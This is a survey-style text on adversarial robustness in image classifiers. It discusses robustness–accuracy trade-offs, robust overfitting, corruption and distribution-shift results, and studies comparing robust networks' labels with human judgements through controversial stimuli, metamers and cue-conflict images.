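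## Does robustness improve accuracy on ordinary and shifted data?

Most images that a classifier labels have not been altered by an attacker. Robust training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary test images. If it brought a network's labels closer to human ones in general, it might improve accuracy on those images, or at least on photographs from a new source, where people do well and conventional networks often fail.

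### The cost on unaltered images

Papers on robust networks usually report accuracy with and without an attack, but rarely report a conventional network's accuracy on the same images. Bunzel made this comparison for all 186 robust models on RobustBench. One baseline is the best result on Papers with Code, a site that collects published scores. Another is the published accuracy of a conventional network with the same architecture, or with a related architecture if nobody had published a figure for the same one. The table gives the robust models' mean shortfall in percentage points.

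| Dataset and norm ball | Against the best network | Against the same or a related architecture | Same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The first column overstates how much accuracy is lost to robustness. The best ImageNet network, CoCa, scores 91.0%, but its makers trained it on billions of images from outside ImageNet. Bunzel also computed a baseline without extra training data, but it is the same 91.0%, so the site evidently failed to label CoCa as using extra data. The architecture baselines are fairer, though 94 of the 184 come from substitute networks. For instance, WideResNet-70-16 is popular for robust training but has no published score for conventional training, so Bunzel used a different network from the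 same family. A few robust models beat their architecture's baseline, but by 0.4 points at most.

Tsipras and colleagues avoided these problems by training the same CIFAR-10 network at several ℓ∞ radii.

| Training radius | Unaltered test images | Attack at the training radius |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.20% | – |
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% |

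Mixing unaltered images into the training at 8/255 restored about five points of the network's ordinary accuracy and lowered its robust accuracy by about four.

Robust models now lose less accuracy on unaltered images than they once did. Bunzel reports that the average robust ImageNet model had an accuracy of 62.6% on these images in 2019 and 77.4% in 2024, and the ten CIFAR-10 models most robust to ℓ∞-bounded perturbations average 93.7%.

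The feature account predicts some loss of accuracy on ordinary test images, because a network that stops using non-robust features loses information that helps classify them. A lower test score is therefore compatible with labelling more as humans do. A different cause for the loss would count against the account, and researchers disagree about the cause.

### A task in which the two goals conflict

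Tsipras and colleagues argued that the conflict between robustness and accuracy can come from the data. In their example, which Tramèr and Boneh later reused, one strong feature matches the label with probability p, say 0.95, and many weak features together identify the class more than 99% of the time. Each weak feature has mean η in the direction of the label, so an ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 2η can make them all look as if they came from the other class.

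Two numbers describe how any classifier behaves here. Let u be its error rate when the strong and weak features point to the same class and that class is correct. Let v be how often it follows the strong feature when the two disagree. On unaltered data they disagree only when the strong feature is wrong, so

$$\text{ordinary error}=p\,u+(1-p)\,v$$

The attack reverses the weak features. Now the two disagree whenever the strong feature is right, and following it gives the correct answer. When the strong feature is wrong, everything points to the wrong class, and the classifier is right only if it makes the kind of mistake that u counts. Hence

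$$\text{accuracy under attack}=p\,v+(1-p)\,u$$

A classifier with a low ordinary error needs a small v, and a classifier that survives the attack needs a large one. If the ordinary error is at most δ, the first equation gives v ≤ (δ − pu)/(1 − p). Putting that into the second, with p at least ½, gives

$$\text{accuracy under attack}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

For p = 0.95 the limit is 19δ. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both. More training data cannot help, because the limit holds for every classifier.

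The theorem's implications for human labels depend on whether the attack changes the correct label. Stutz and colleagues argue that it does, so the attacked inputs are not proper adversarial examples. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, a well-informed observer would choose the opposite class for more than 99% of attacked inputs, because the attacked weak features favour it. If they are right, the "robust" classifier is making invariance errors.

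Suppose instead that people see only the strong feature. Then the attack does not change their labels, and the robust classifier agrees with them every time. But these people would match only 95% of the dataset's labels, so predicting those labels conflicts with labelling as people do. This interpretation is the most favourable to the feature account, but it fits photographs less well because their labels come from people.

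### Too little data, or the wrong kind of training

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) starts from the opposite assumption, that people classify both accurately and robustly. On that assumption, any conflict between accuracy and robustness must come from how networks learn from limited data. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated the point about people, noting that networks outscore people on some benchmarks, possibly because they use brittle features that people ignore.

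Raghunathan and colleagues showed that extra training data can make a model less accurate even when every label is correct. Suppose the correct output is a weighted sum of three inputs, and a learner must recover the weights (θ₁, θ₂, θ₃) = (1, 0, 1). Among all the weights that fit its data, the learner picks the set with the smallest ℓ2 norm.

1. The learner sees the input (0, 0, 1) with output 1. It settles on (0, 0, 1), which is wrong only about the first weight.
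2. It now also sees (1, 1, 0), correctly labelled 1. The smallest weights that fit both are (½, ½, 1), which are wrong about the first weight and the second.

The squared error on new data depends on how much each input varies. If the second input has nine times the variance of the first, the expected error rises from 1 to ¼ + 9/4 = 2.5, in units of the first input's variance. The true weights fit the added example exactly, but the learner favors small weights, so it spread part of the correction to the second input's weight, where an error of the same size adds nine times as much to the expected squared error. With enough varied examples the problem disappears, since only the true weights would fit them all.

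Their remedy, robust self-training, uses unlabelled images. A conventionally trained network labels them, and a second network then undergoes adversarial training on these images and the original labelled ones. This is meant to keep the second network's predictions close to the first's on ordinary images. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that in linear regression without noise, and with unlimited unlabelled data, the method completely removes the loss of accuracy on ordinary data. For CIFAR-10 they used 500,000 unlabelled images and tried two kinds of adversarial training.

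One of these is the usual method of Mądry and colleagues. The other is TRADES, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. The paper splits robust error into the network's error on unaltered images and its "boundary error", the share of images that it classifies correctly until an attacker moves them across a class boundary. TRADES penalises both, with a weight that sets the balance between them.

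| CIFAR-10 training | Unaltered images | ℓ∞ attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Usual adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Conventional, with the unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Usual adversarial training, with the unlabelled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES, with the unlabelled images | 89.7% | 63.1% |

More data raised both figures, so a good part of the accuracy loss was avoidable, but some remained. Conventional training also gains from the unlabelled images. When both methods use the same data, the usual method of robust training lowers accuracy by 7.9 points without those images and by 4.6 points with them.

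Training for robustness to rotations and shifts did not reduce accuracy. Training on the worst of ten random transformations gave 95.0% accuracy on unaltered images, against 94.6% for conventional training, and adding the unlabelled images raised it to 95.8%. A network can therefore learn one human invariance without losing accuracy, which weakens the case that the accuracy lost in ℓ∞ training is a consequence of human-like labelling in general.

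The two groups disagree about how the loss of ordinary accuracy changes with the size of the training set. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when images were scarce, especially on MNIST, and reduced it as the training set grew. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in ordinary accuracy between standard and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 shrank as labelled images were added, and they expect it to close with unlimited data. They cite a theoretical study by Min and colleagues in which, for a weak attacker, the gap first widens and then closes. Each group may have seen one part of such a curve, but there are too few labelled CIFAR-10 images to trace all of it.

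*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* also concludes that the trade-off is "not intrinsic", because examples from different classes are far apart in standard datasets. It acknowledges that closer pairs may exist but be too rare to appear in a test set.

Some newer methods change the training procedure instead of the data. Wang and colleagues average copies of a classifier, one trained on unaltered images and another on attacked ones. They report a milder trade-off between robustness and accuracy on ordinary images.

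### Why robustness takes more examples

Part of the cost may exist because robust accuracy is harder to learn from the same number of images. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for two classes of points scattered around opposite centres:

$$x\sim\mathcal N(y\,\theta,\;\sigma^2 I),\qquad y=\pm1$$

Suppose the data have 10,000 dimensions, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, and σ = 5, so the noise in each measurement is five times the signal. A learner gets one labelled example (x, y), uses w = yx as its weights, and classifies each new point x′ by the sign of w·x′.

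For a new point of class +1, this score averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so after training on one example the learner misclassifies roughly one point in 20,000. An ℓ∞ attacker can lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The weights are mostly noise and average about 4.1 in absolute value, so with ε = 0.5 the reduction is about 20,000. This lowers the average score to about −10,000, and robust accuracy is practically zero.

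If the learner averages ten examples, much of the noise cancels and the weights shrink to about 1.5 in size, so the same attacker can lower the score by only 7,500. The average score under attack stays positive, at about 2,500, with a standard deviation near 900, so robust accuracy exceeds 99%.

The attacker exploits random weights that did no harm on ordinary data. Schmidt and colleagues proved that every learning method needs more examples to be robust. When the noise is about as strong as it can be with one example still enough for ordinary accuracy, the number needed for robustness grows at least in proportion to ε²√d/log d, where ε is the perturbation bound and d is the number of input dimensions.

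The same pattern appeared in real images. A wide network trained on CIFAR-10 withstood attacks on nearly all its training images but only 47% of test images, although it classified about 87% of unaltered test images correctly. On a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

The human-label reading can explain this. A robust network must be right throughout a ball, not just at its centre, so it has to capture the difference between the classes more exactly. In the Gaussian example, more data moves the weights away from chance features of the sample and toward the real difference between the classes.

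But the amount of extra training data that robustness requires also depends on the kind of data. In a second model of the data, every measurement is exactly +1 or −1. Rounding each value to the nearer of the two undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so one example is enough for robust accuracy too. When Schmidt and colleagues built a similar thresholding step into MNIST networks, the networks needed far fewer images to become robust, but the step had no effect on CIFAR-10. A high robust score on MNIST can thus come from thresholding nearly binary pixels, without any better knowledge of digits.

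### Robust accuracy can fall during training

Engineers usually train a conventional network for as long as is practical, because longer training rarely lowers its test accuracy. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that prolonged adversarial training, by contrast, leads to what they call "robust overfitting". On CIFAR-10, robust test accuracy peaked shortly after the first planned cut in the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) and then declined, while the network kept improving against attacks on its training images.

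| Dataset and norm | Robust accuracy, peak → end | Ordinary accuracy, same two points |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers, ℓ∞ | 61.0% → 54.4% | 89.8% → 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 56.8% → 48.6% | 86.1% → 86.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 71.6% → 68.9% | 88.7% → 89.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 28.1% → 21.4% | 52.7% → 54.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 | 43.2% → 37.5% | 62.5% → 60.1% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 37.3% → 14.5% | 63.0% → 49.5% |

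In four of the six rows, ordinary accuracy rose slightly while robust accuracy fell. Both fell on ImageNet and on CIFAR-100 with ℓ2 attacks. The ImageNet run resumed training a published network, and its results fluctuated widely from one pass through the data to the next.

Rice and colleagues found that stopping early worked about as well as any other remedy they tried, and that only combining it with unlabelled images was clearly better. With early stopping, the usual adversarial training reached 57.7% robust accuracy, compared with the 45.8% that Raghunathan and colleagues list for the same architecture and type of attack. Raghunathan and colleagues got 58.5%, only slightly more, by adding half a million unlabelled images. Those images therefore improved robust accuracy less, and ordinary accuracy more, than the table suggests.

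The human-label reading doesn't explain robust overfitting. If robust accuracy tracks how far a network relies on the features people use, the CIFAR-10 network relied on them less and less late in training, even as its labels on ordinary images agreed with people's slightly more often. A return to non-robust features might explain the gain on ordinary images, but an attacker can exploit those features on the training images too, where the network's robustness kept improving.

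Memorisation is a more likely cause. A network can learn to resist attacks around each training image individually, much as Nakkiran's network became fragile by memorising wrong labels. Whatever the cause, a network can be robust in tens of thousands of norm balls because it was trained on those images. Robustness on training images is therefore very poor evidence that a network labels as humans do.

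### Noise, blur, fog and contrast

Blur, fog and random noise degrade real photographs but are not aimed at a particular network. Random noise has a direct geometric link to adversarial examples, which Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) explain in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*.

Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value of an image, and let μ be the share of noisy copies that a classifier gets wrong. If the class boundary is flat, the ℓ2 distance from the original image to the nearest error is

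$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away. The noisy copies themselves lie much farther off, at about 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 image. A classifier that fails on one in a hundred random changes of size 5.5 therefore also fails on a well-chosen change less than a twentieth as large.

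The decision boundaries of neural networks aren't flat, but Ford and colleagues found that for most test images in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the nearest adversarial example was about as close as a flat boundary would predict from the error rate in noise. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 also raised the amount of noise that the network could tolerate, and training on noisy images increased the distance to the nearest error.

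Greater tolerance of noise makes a classifier agree more with people, who can recognise pictures through a good deal of noise. But any classifier with a flat boundary would become more tolerant if the boundary moved farther from the images, whatever features it used. Tolerance of noise is therefore weak evidence that a network recognises things as people do.

Ford and colleagues found that robust training improved accuracy under noise and many kinds of blur but reduced it under fog and low contrast. On the most severe contrast setting of CIFAR-10-C, accuracy was 85.66% for a conventional network and 55.29% for an adversarially trained one. People have little trouble with moderate fog, so here robust training moved the network's labels away from human ones.

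Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, looked for the reason in spatial frequency. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, from broad patches of light and dark (low frequencies) to fine detail (high frequencies). Noise has a much larger share of its power in fine detail than natural images do. Blur mostly removes fine detail, while fog and contrast changes mainly affect the broad patches.

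Yin and colleagues added one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 images, each with an ℓ2 norm of 4. The conventional network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network was much less sensitive to high frequencies but somewhat more sensitive to the lowest ones. The conventional network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one on images with random noise added only at the lowest frequencies.

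They also trained ImageNet networks on pictures that kept only fine detail. The remaining patterns are almost invisible to people, yet the networks classified more than half of the test pictures correctly. This is good independent evidence that useful patterns exist which people don't use. Robust training evidently makes a network rely less on such patterns and more on broad structure, which fog and low contrast damage.

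The failure on low contrast may also have a simpler explanation. Reducing contrast to a tenth turns a difference of 80 brightness levels between an object and its background into a difference of 8, and a network trained at 8/255 has learned to ignore changes of that size. It may therefore ignore what remains of the object as it would a perturbation, which would make the failure a kind of invariance error.

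Frequency doesn't explain everything. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average frequencies as fog, expecting this to improve its accuracy on foggy images, but its accuracy under the heaviest fog dropped from 74.3% to 46.3%. AutoAugment, which trains on varied, ordinary image edits without attacks, improved accuracy on nearly all the corruptions and did best overall.

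### Photographs from new sources

In a natural distribution shift, the photographs were collected differently or show different scenes, but have no added noise or fog. In 2020, Taori, Dave and colleagues compared 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. Models with higher ordinary accuracy also tend to do better on shifted photographs, so the researchers measured how much better a model did than its ordinary accuracy would predict, which they called "effective robustness".

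They found that robustness to synthetic changes, including adversarial ones, often carried over little or not at all to natural shifts. Most techniques for making models robust gave no surplus. The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets, and even that left a wide gap. This is among the most damaging results for the claim that robustness brings a network's labels closer to human ones everywhere, because people label these new photographs with little difficulty.

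Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi found one way that robust training can make a model less robust to distribution shift. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022), they divided the features in a linear model into core features, which belong to the object, and spurious features, which only accompany it in the training data. Training against ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks increased the model's reliance on spurious features, while training against ℓ∞ attacks did so only when the spurious features were larger in scale than the core ones.

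They then tested twenty adversarially trained networks on five image datasets and found that these networks relied more on backgrounds than conventionally trained ones did. This fits the Gaussian model of Ilyas and colleagues, in which robust training favours large measurements over precise ones. If the large measurement is the green background behind a frog, the network becomes more robust but labels images less as a person would, and it mislabels the frog when it sits on a road.

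*OODRobustBench*, which first appeared in 2023, tests whether 706 robust models keep their robust accuracy under 23 shifts in the images. Robust accuracy dropped severely on shifted data, but models that were more robust on the original test set were generally also more robust on the shifted ones, and the relationship was nearly linear. Robustness is therefore not specific to one test set. The paper also projects that existing methods are unlikely to reach high robustness on shifted data, however well they do on the original images.

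### Where attacks in training have helped

Robust networks have a clearer advantage in transfer learning, where an engineer takes a network trained on ImageNet and retrains its last layer or the whole network on another, usually smaller, dataset. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compared robust and conventional networks on twelve such datasets. The robust networks were less accurate on ImageNet but often more accurate after the transfer.

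The feature account would predict this. Patterns peculiar to ImageNet raise the ImageNet score but help less elsewhere, whereas features that describe visible objects should help with many tasks. However, the engineer supplies new labels, and the retrained network can learn from them which features matter. Successful transfer therefore shows that a robust network represents useful information, but not that it labeled unfamiliar pictures as humans do before it was retrained.

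Training on attacked images can also raise accuracy on ImageNet itself. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2020), Xie, Tan and colleagues described a method called AdvProp. They suspected that training on attacked images hurts ordinary accuracy because these images have different statistics from clean ones. Many networks contain layers that rescale activations using their average and spread across the current batch of images. AdvProp gives attacked images their own set of these layers during training and uses only the ordinary set at test time. It raised the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large network, by 0.7 points on ImageNet and by 7.0 points on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that other classifiers had got wrong.

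AdvProp shows that training on adversarial images need not reduce accuracy. But it is designed to improve accuracy on clean and shifted images, and a network can gain that accuracy without being robust to norm-bounded perturbations. The gain is therefore better evidence that adversarial examples are useful as extra training data than that robust accuracy measures human-like labelling.

A more recent success involves bird sounds. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) used training and test recordings that differ sharply. The training recordings were usually made by pointing a microphone at one bird. The test recordings come from devices left running outdoors, where several species may call at once over wind or traffic. The researchers turned each recording into a spectrogram, a picture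 of how its frequencies change over time, and applied small ℓ∞ perturbations to that picture.

Adversarial training improved performance on unattacked test recordings by up to 10.5%, averaged over the test sets. Performance here means how well the model ranks recordings for each species. The gain is relative, so a 10.5% improvement would raise a score of 0.40 to about 0.44. Training against attacks on the model's internal representation, rather than its answers, improved performance by up to 7.9%. The models also became more resistant to attack.

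During training, the method perturbs both the network's inputs and its parameters, while the conventional training used for comparison perturbs neither. The perturbed inputs may therefore account for only part of the improvement. The kind of shift may matter too. Wind, traffic and a different microphone add noise to a recording or change its fine detail, and robust image networks also gain most on noisy images. New photographs of familiar objects differ in viewpoint, setting and composition, which small changes to pixel values do not reproduce.

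## Do robust models categorise unfamiliar images as people do?

Salvatore and colleagues found that robust networks are less likely than ordinary ones to label pure noise as a cat, so training against small perturbations also affects how networks label images far from any photograph. To find out whether those labels match human ones, researchers have to show people the same images. Ordinary photographs are of little use for this, because two accurate networks will give the same label to nearly every photograph, even if they recognise cats from entirely different evidence.

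A controversial stimulus is an image built so that two models confidently give it different labels. Researchers ask people what the image shows, and at least one of the models must disagree with their answer. This test doesn't assume that human labels stay fixed within some distance of a photograph.

### Robust networks against ordinary ones

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, started from random noise and changed the pixels step by step to raise this score:

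$$c=\min\{\,p_A(a),\;1-p_A(b),\;p_B(b),\;1-p_B(a)\,\}$$

Here p_A(a) is the probability model A assigns to class a being present. For the digits 7 and 3, for instance, the score is high only if model A assigns a high probability to 7 and a low one to 3, while model B does the opposite. The models gave a separate probability for each class, so they could assign high probabilities to two digits in one image, or to none.

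Golan and colleagues compared nine MNIST models this way. Thirty people looked at 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary test digits, and rated how likely each digit was to be present. A second experiment tested seven CIFAR-10 models in the same way, with 60 people. A model's score was the correlation between its probabilities and a person's ratings.

On CIFAR-10, two adversarially trained networks, one for the ℓ∞ norm and one for ℓ2, predicted people's ratings better than the ordinary networks. Only JEM-20, which learns how likely an image is as well as how to label it, did better. On the controversial images alone, its lead over the robust networks was not statistically significant. People usually saw no object in the images made so that two ordinary networks would disagree.

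On MNIST, the ℓ2-trained network came fourth, but the ℓ∞-trained network and the ordinary networks did significantly worse. The ℓ∞-trained network's robustness comes partly from thresholds that suit nearly black-and-white pixels, which may be why it transferred so poorly to images made from noise.

Of the nine models compared on MNIST, ABS, the generative model from the digit studies, best predicted people's ratings. But it had missed most of the ℓ∞ changes that Tramèr and colleagues made to turn one digit into another, so the model that best matches people on one set of strange digits can still do badly on another.

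None of the models predicted a person's ratings as well as other people's ratings did. Comparing two models also shows only which is closer to people, and the closer one may still differ greatly from them.

### Robust networks against each other

The most direct test of robust networks is *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026). It made four robust ImageNet classifiers, all trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of 4/255, compete with one another. In Golan and colleagues' earlier experiments, contests between two robust networks had often produced images in which people recognised nothing. Such images show that a network disagrees with people, but they give little information about where its boundary between lions and trucks lies.

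To get images with recognisable content, Reznik and colleagues searched the inputs of BigGAN, a network that generates pictures resembling ImageNet photographs:

1. Pick two classifiers, f and g, and assign each a different class, A for f and B for g.
2. Give BigGAN 128 numbers that determine the picture's appearance and two more that set the mixture of the two classes.
3. Score the picture x by the loss −log f(A | x) − log g(B | x), which is low only if each classifier gives its assigned class a high probability.
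4. Generate 22 candidates, shift the search toward the inputs with the lowest loss, and repeat for up to 500 rounds.

The search does not use the classifiers' gradients, so hidden gradients give a network no advantage. The eight classes, including golden retriever, lion, race car and container ship, gave 56 ordered pairs. With six pairs of classifiers and three images for each combination of class pair and classifier pair, the final set had 1,008 images.

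Sixty people each judged 168 of the images, without a time limit, and every image received ten judgements. Participants chose between the two classes assigned to the classifiers and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. The table shows how often each classifier matched an individual's choice on the images made to make it disagree with another classifier. The last column also takes confidence into account and runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship.

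| Classifier | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Agreement with people | Confidence-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 42.2% | 51.3% | 0.102 |
| ViT-B/16 | 49.7% | 48.6% | 0.021 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 60.1% | 50.8% | 0.148 |
| Swin-L | 62.3% | 49.3% | 0.074 |

People agreed with each other far more than the classifiers agreed with them. The majority vote of the other nine viewers matched a person's choice on 85.0% to 86.8% of trials. Even on images that all ten viewers put in the same class, the classifiers matched people's choices only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time, so ambiguous pictures don't explain the classifiers' low scores. When people said they were certain, the classifiers matched them 48.0% to 52.6% of the time, while other viewers' votes matched them at least 92.6% of the time.

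The confidence-weighted score was significantly above zero only for the two convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L. Their more confident choices tended slightly toward the human answer.

### What agreement at chance means

Part of this result follows from the design. The two classifiers gave opposite answers on every image, and each participant had to choose one of those answers, so every choice matched exactly one classifier. Average agreement with participants across all four classifiers therefore had to be about 50%, however human-like they were as a group.

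The individual scores could have been very different. Reznik and colleagues simulated participants whose choices followed one classifier's preferences, with as much variation between people as in the real data. That classifier agreed with the simulated people on 85.5% to 87.9% of its images. A classifier that divided these classes as people do would therefore have won nearly all its contests, and the other three would have averaged about 38%.

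The real scores therefore show that none of the four closely matches people and that none was much closer than the rest. They don't show how large the mismatch is. Two classifiers that each agree with people on 95% of BigGAN's pictures would average 50% once a search had picked out the pictures on which they disagree, and so would two that each agree with people on only 70%.

Scores on images designed to make other classifiers disagree are more informative about the size of the gap between robust models and people. On those images, the same four classifiers agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust networks from RobustBench, none of which had been used to make the images. Their agreement with an individual participant ranged from 60.7% to 73.2% and averaged 67.3%, whereas two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. This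 14-point gap is substantial, given that random guessing would score 50%.

Across these 17 networks, robust accuracy ranged from 38.8% to 61.4% but did not predict agreement with people, and neither did ordinary accuracy or network size. With so few networks, however, a correlation would need to be about 0.5 to be distinguishable from chance, so this comparison could have missed a modest benefit from extra robustness.

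Even the 67.3% agreement with people was measured only on pictures that two robust classifiers had labelled differently, so it is not the rate for unfamiliar images in general. Similar networks may also do poorly on these pictures. Scores on unoptimised BigGAN pictures would have shown how much of the gap comes from this selection. People also had an advantage because nobody can search for images that expose an individual's quirks, which Reznik and colleagues acknowledge may exist.

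The experiment's biggest omission is a comparison with ordinary networks. Without one, it can't show how adversarial training affected agreement with people. It also tests only one norm and radius, and participants had to choose one of the two classes even when they saw neither. The results count heavily against treating high robust accuracy as proof of human-like categories, but they are compatible with robust training making categories somewhat more human-like.

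Pairs of the 17 robust networks gave the same label only 67.2% of the time, about as often as they agreed with people. If the networks had all learned the same non-human way of dividing the classes, they would have agreed with each other much more often. This suggests that many of their departures from human labels are specific to each network.

### Model metamers

A second method starts from inputs that a network treats as the same. In vision science, metamers are physically different stimuli that look identical to people, such as two mixtures of light that produce the same yellow. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) built the equivalent for neural networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A model metamer is a synthetic input that produces nearly the same internal activations in a network as a natural input does.

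To make a metamer, they recorded a network's activations for a photograph at a chosen layer, then adjusted the pixels of a white-noise image by gradient descent until its activations at that layer matched. They kept the result only if the match was far closer than between random pairs of images and the network gave both pictures the same label. Matching one layer also matches every later layer, because each is computed from the one before. Participants then sorted the metamers into 16 categories, where guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

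If a network ignores only what people ignore when they name an object, people should recognise its metamers. For ordinary networks, people recognised metamers less often with each successive layer and were close to chance by the end. Many metamers from late layers looked like noise. Networks trained without labels gave similar results.

Engstrom and colleagues had run much the same search on robust networks and judged the pictures by eye. Feather and colleagues tested those judgements with human participants, who recognised the metamers of each of five adversarially trained vision networks significantly more often than those of its ordinary version. Training on random perturbations of the same size brought no such benefit. The type of training accounted for more than 85% of the relevant variation in the statistical analysis, but that figure measures how consistently participants improved,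 not how many more images they recognised. Metamers from the late layers of robust networks were still harder to recognise than photographs.

Feather and colleagues also tried to get the same benefit without robust training by adding a preference for smooth pictures when they made metamers for an ordinary network. Recognition improved, but less than with adversarial training. The gain from robust training therefore doesn't come only from removing grainy noise.

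Adversarial training also made the metamers of speech-recognition networks easier to understand in most cases, when people had to identify a word from 793 possibilities. It helped more when the perturbations altered a simulated response of the inner ear than when they altered the sound wave itself.

### Why recognisable metamers and robustness come apart

Across 26 vision networks, robustness and metamer recognition were correlated at 0.73. Most of this came from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues conclude that something about adversarial training makes metamers more recognisable, but that the amount of robustness it produces does not drive the effect. Reznik and colleagues' 17 networks fit the same pattern.

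The two tests check opposite requirements. If people can't distinguish an image from a photograph of a dog, a robust network must label that image "dog". A network passes the metamer test only if people label as "dog" every image that the network represents identically to the photograph. A network that labels every image "dog" meets the first requirement but fails the second. A network that merely copies its input meets the second, because its only metamer is the photograph itself, but it may be useless for recognition. In the terms used earlier, an unrecognisable metamer is an invariance error with no limit on the size of the change.

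Feather and colleagues supported this with two modified versions of AlexNet, an early image classifier. LowpassAlexNet filters out fine detail before it reduces an image's resolution. VOneAlexNet begins with fixed filters modelled on the brain's first visual area and adds noise to their responses during training. The two were about equally robust, but people recognised LowpassAlexNet's metamers much more often.

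That comparison may be unreliable. Hoak, Li and McDaniel's later study, *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, had to leave out seven networks with the same brain-inspired first stage because that stage interfered with the gradients that AutoAttack needs. They suspect that earlier work overestimated the robustness of such networks. If so, VOneAlexNet may not have been as robust as LowpassAlexNet. The weak correlation among the 25 adversarially trained networks doesn't depend on this pair.

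Other networks also had trouble recognising an ordinary network's metamers, and their accuracy on a set of metamers correlated closely with people's. Each network seems to ignore some differences that neither people nor other networks ignore. Metamers from robust networks were easier for other networks to recognise, so adversarial training apparently makes a network stop ignoring some of these differences.

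### Shape, texture and shared mistakes

People mostly recognise objects by their shape, whereas networks trained on ImageNet rely heavily on texture. Researchers test this with cue-conflict images, such as the outline of an elephant filled with a lion's fur. A 2021 benchmark by Geirhos and colleagues combines these with sketches, silhouettes and images distorted in twelve ways, all labelled by people in a laboratory. The original analysis covered only one robust architecture, a ResNet-50 trained against ℓ2-bounded perturbations.

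In *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training*, Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper ran the benchmark on more networks, including XCiT, a transformer. The robust networks in the table were trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of 4/255. For cue-conflict images, the table gives the share labelled by shape.

| Test | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, robust | XCiT-S12, ordinary | XCiT-S12, robust | People |
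|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | 17.42% | 43.05% | 25.55% | 46.80% | 77.55% |
| Silhouettes | 48.12% | 58.75% | 61.88% | 63.75% | 75.31% |
| Edge drawings | 23.75% | 25.62% | 37.50% | 31.87% | 87.12% |
| Rotation | 73.91% | 64.06% | 81.41% | 70.70% | 84.51% |
| Uniform noise | 37.97% | 26.25% | 55.62% | 40.47% | 55.37% |
| Changed contrast | 83.62% | 29.25% | 98.88% | 47.62% | 66.09% |

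Robust training more than doubled the ResNet's reliance on shape and closed over 40% of its gap with people. On edge drawings, which contain almost nothing but shape, both robust networks were still more than 50 points behind people. This suggests that they don't recognise shapes as people do. They may just rely less on fine texture, and so classify by outline more often when the two conflict. Robust training also reduced their accuracy on rotated, noisy and altered-contrast images, widening the gap with people on rotation and noise.

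Overall accuracy can hide differences in which images a network gets wrong. Error consistency measures whether two observers make mistakes on the same images more often than their accuracies alone would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where c_obs is the share of images that both get right or both get wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. Two observers who are each right 80% of the time would coincide on 68% of images by chance. If they actually coincide on 76%, κ is 0.25.

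Adversarial training raised error consistency with people from 17.9% to 24.7% for the ResNet-50 and from 19.5% to 24.1% for XCiT-S12. The robust networks therefore make more of their mistakes on the images that people also get wrong, but most of their error pattern still differs from people's. Part of this modest gain may arise because blur and lost contrast make some images hard for both people and networks.

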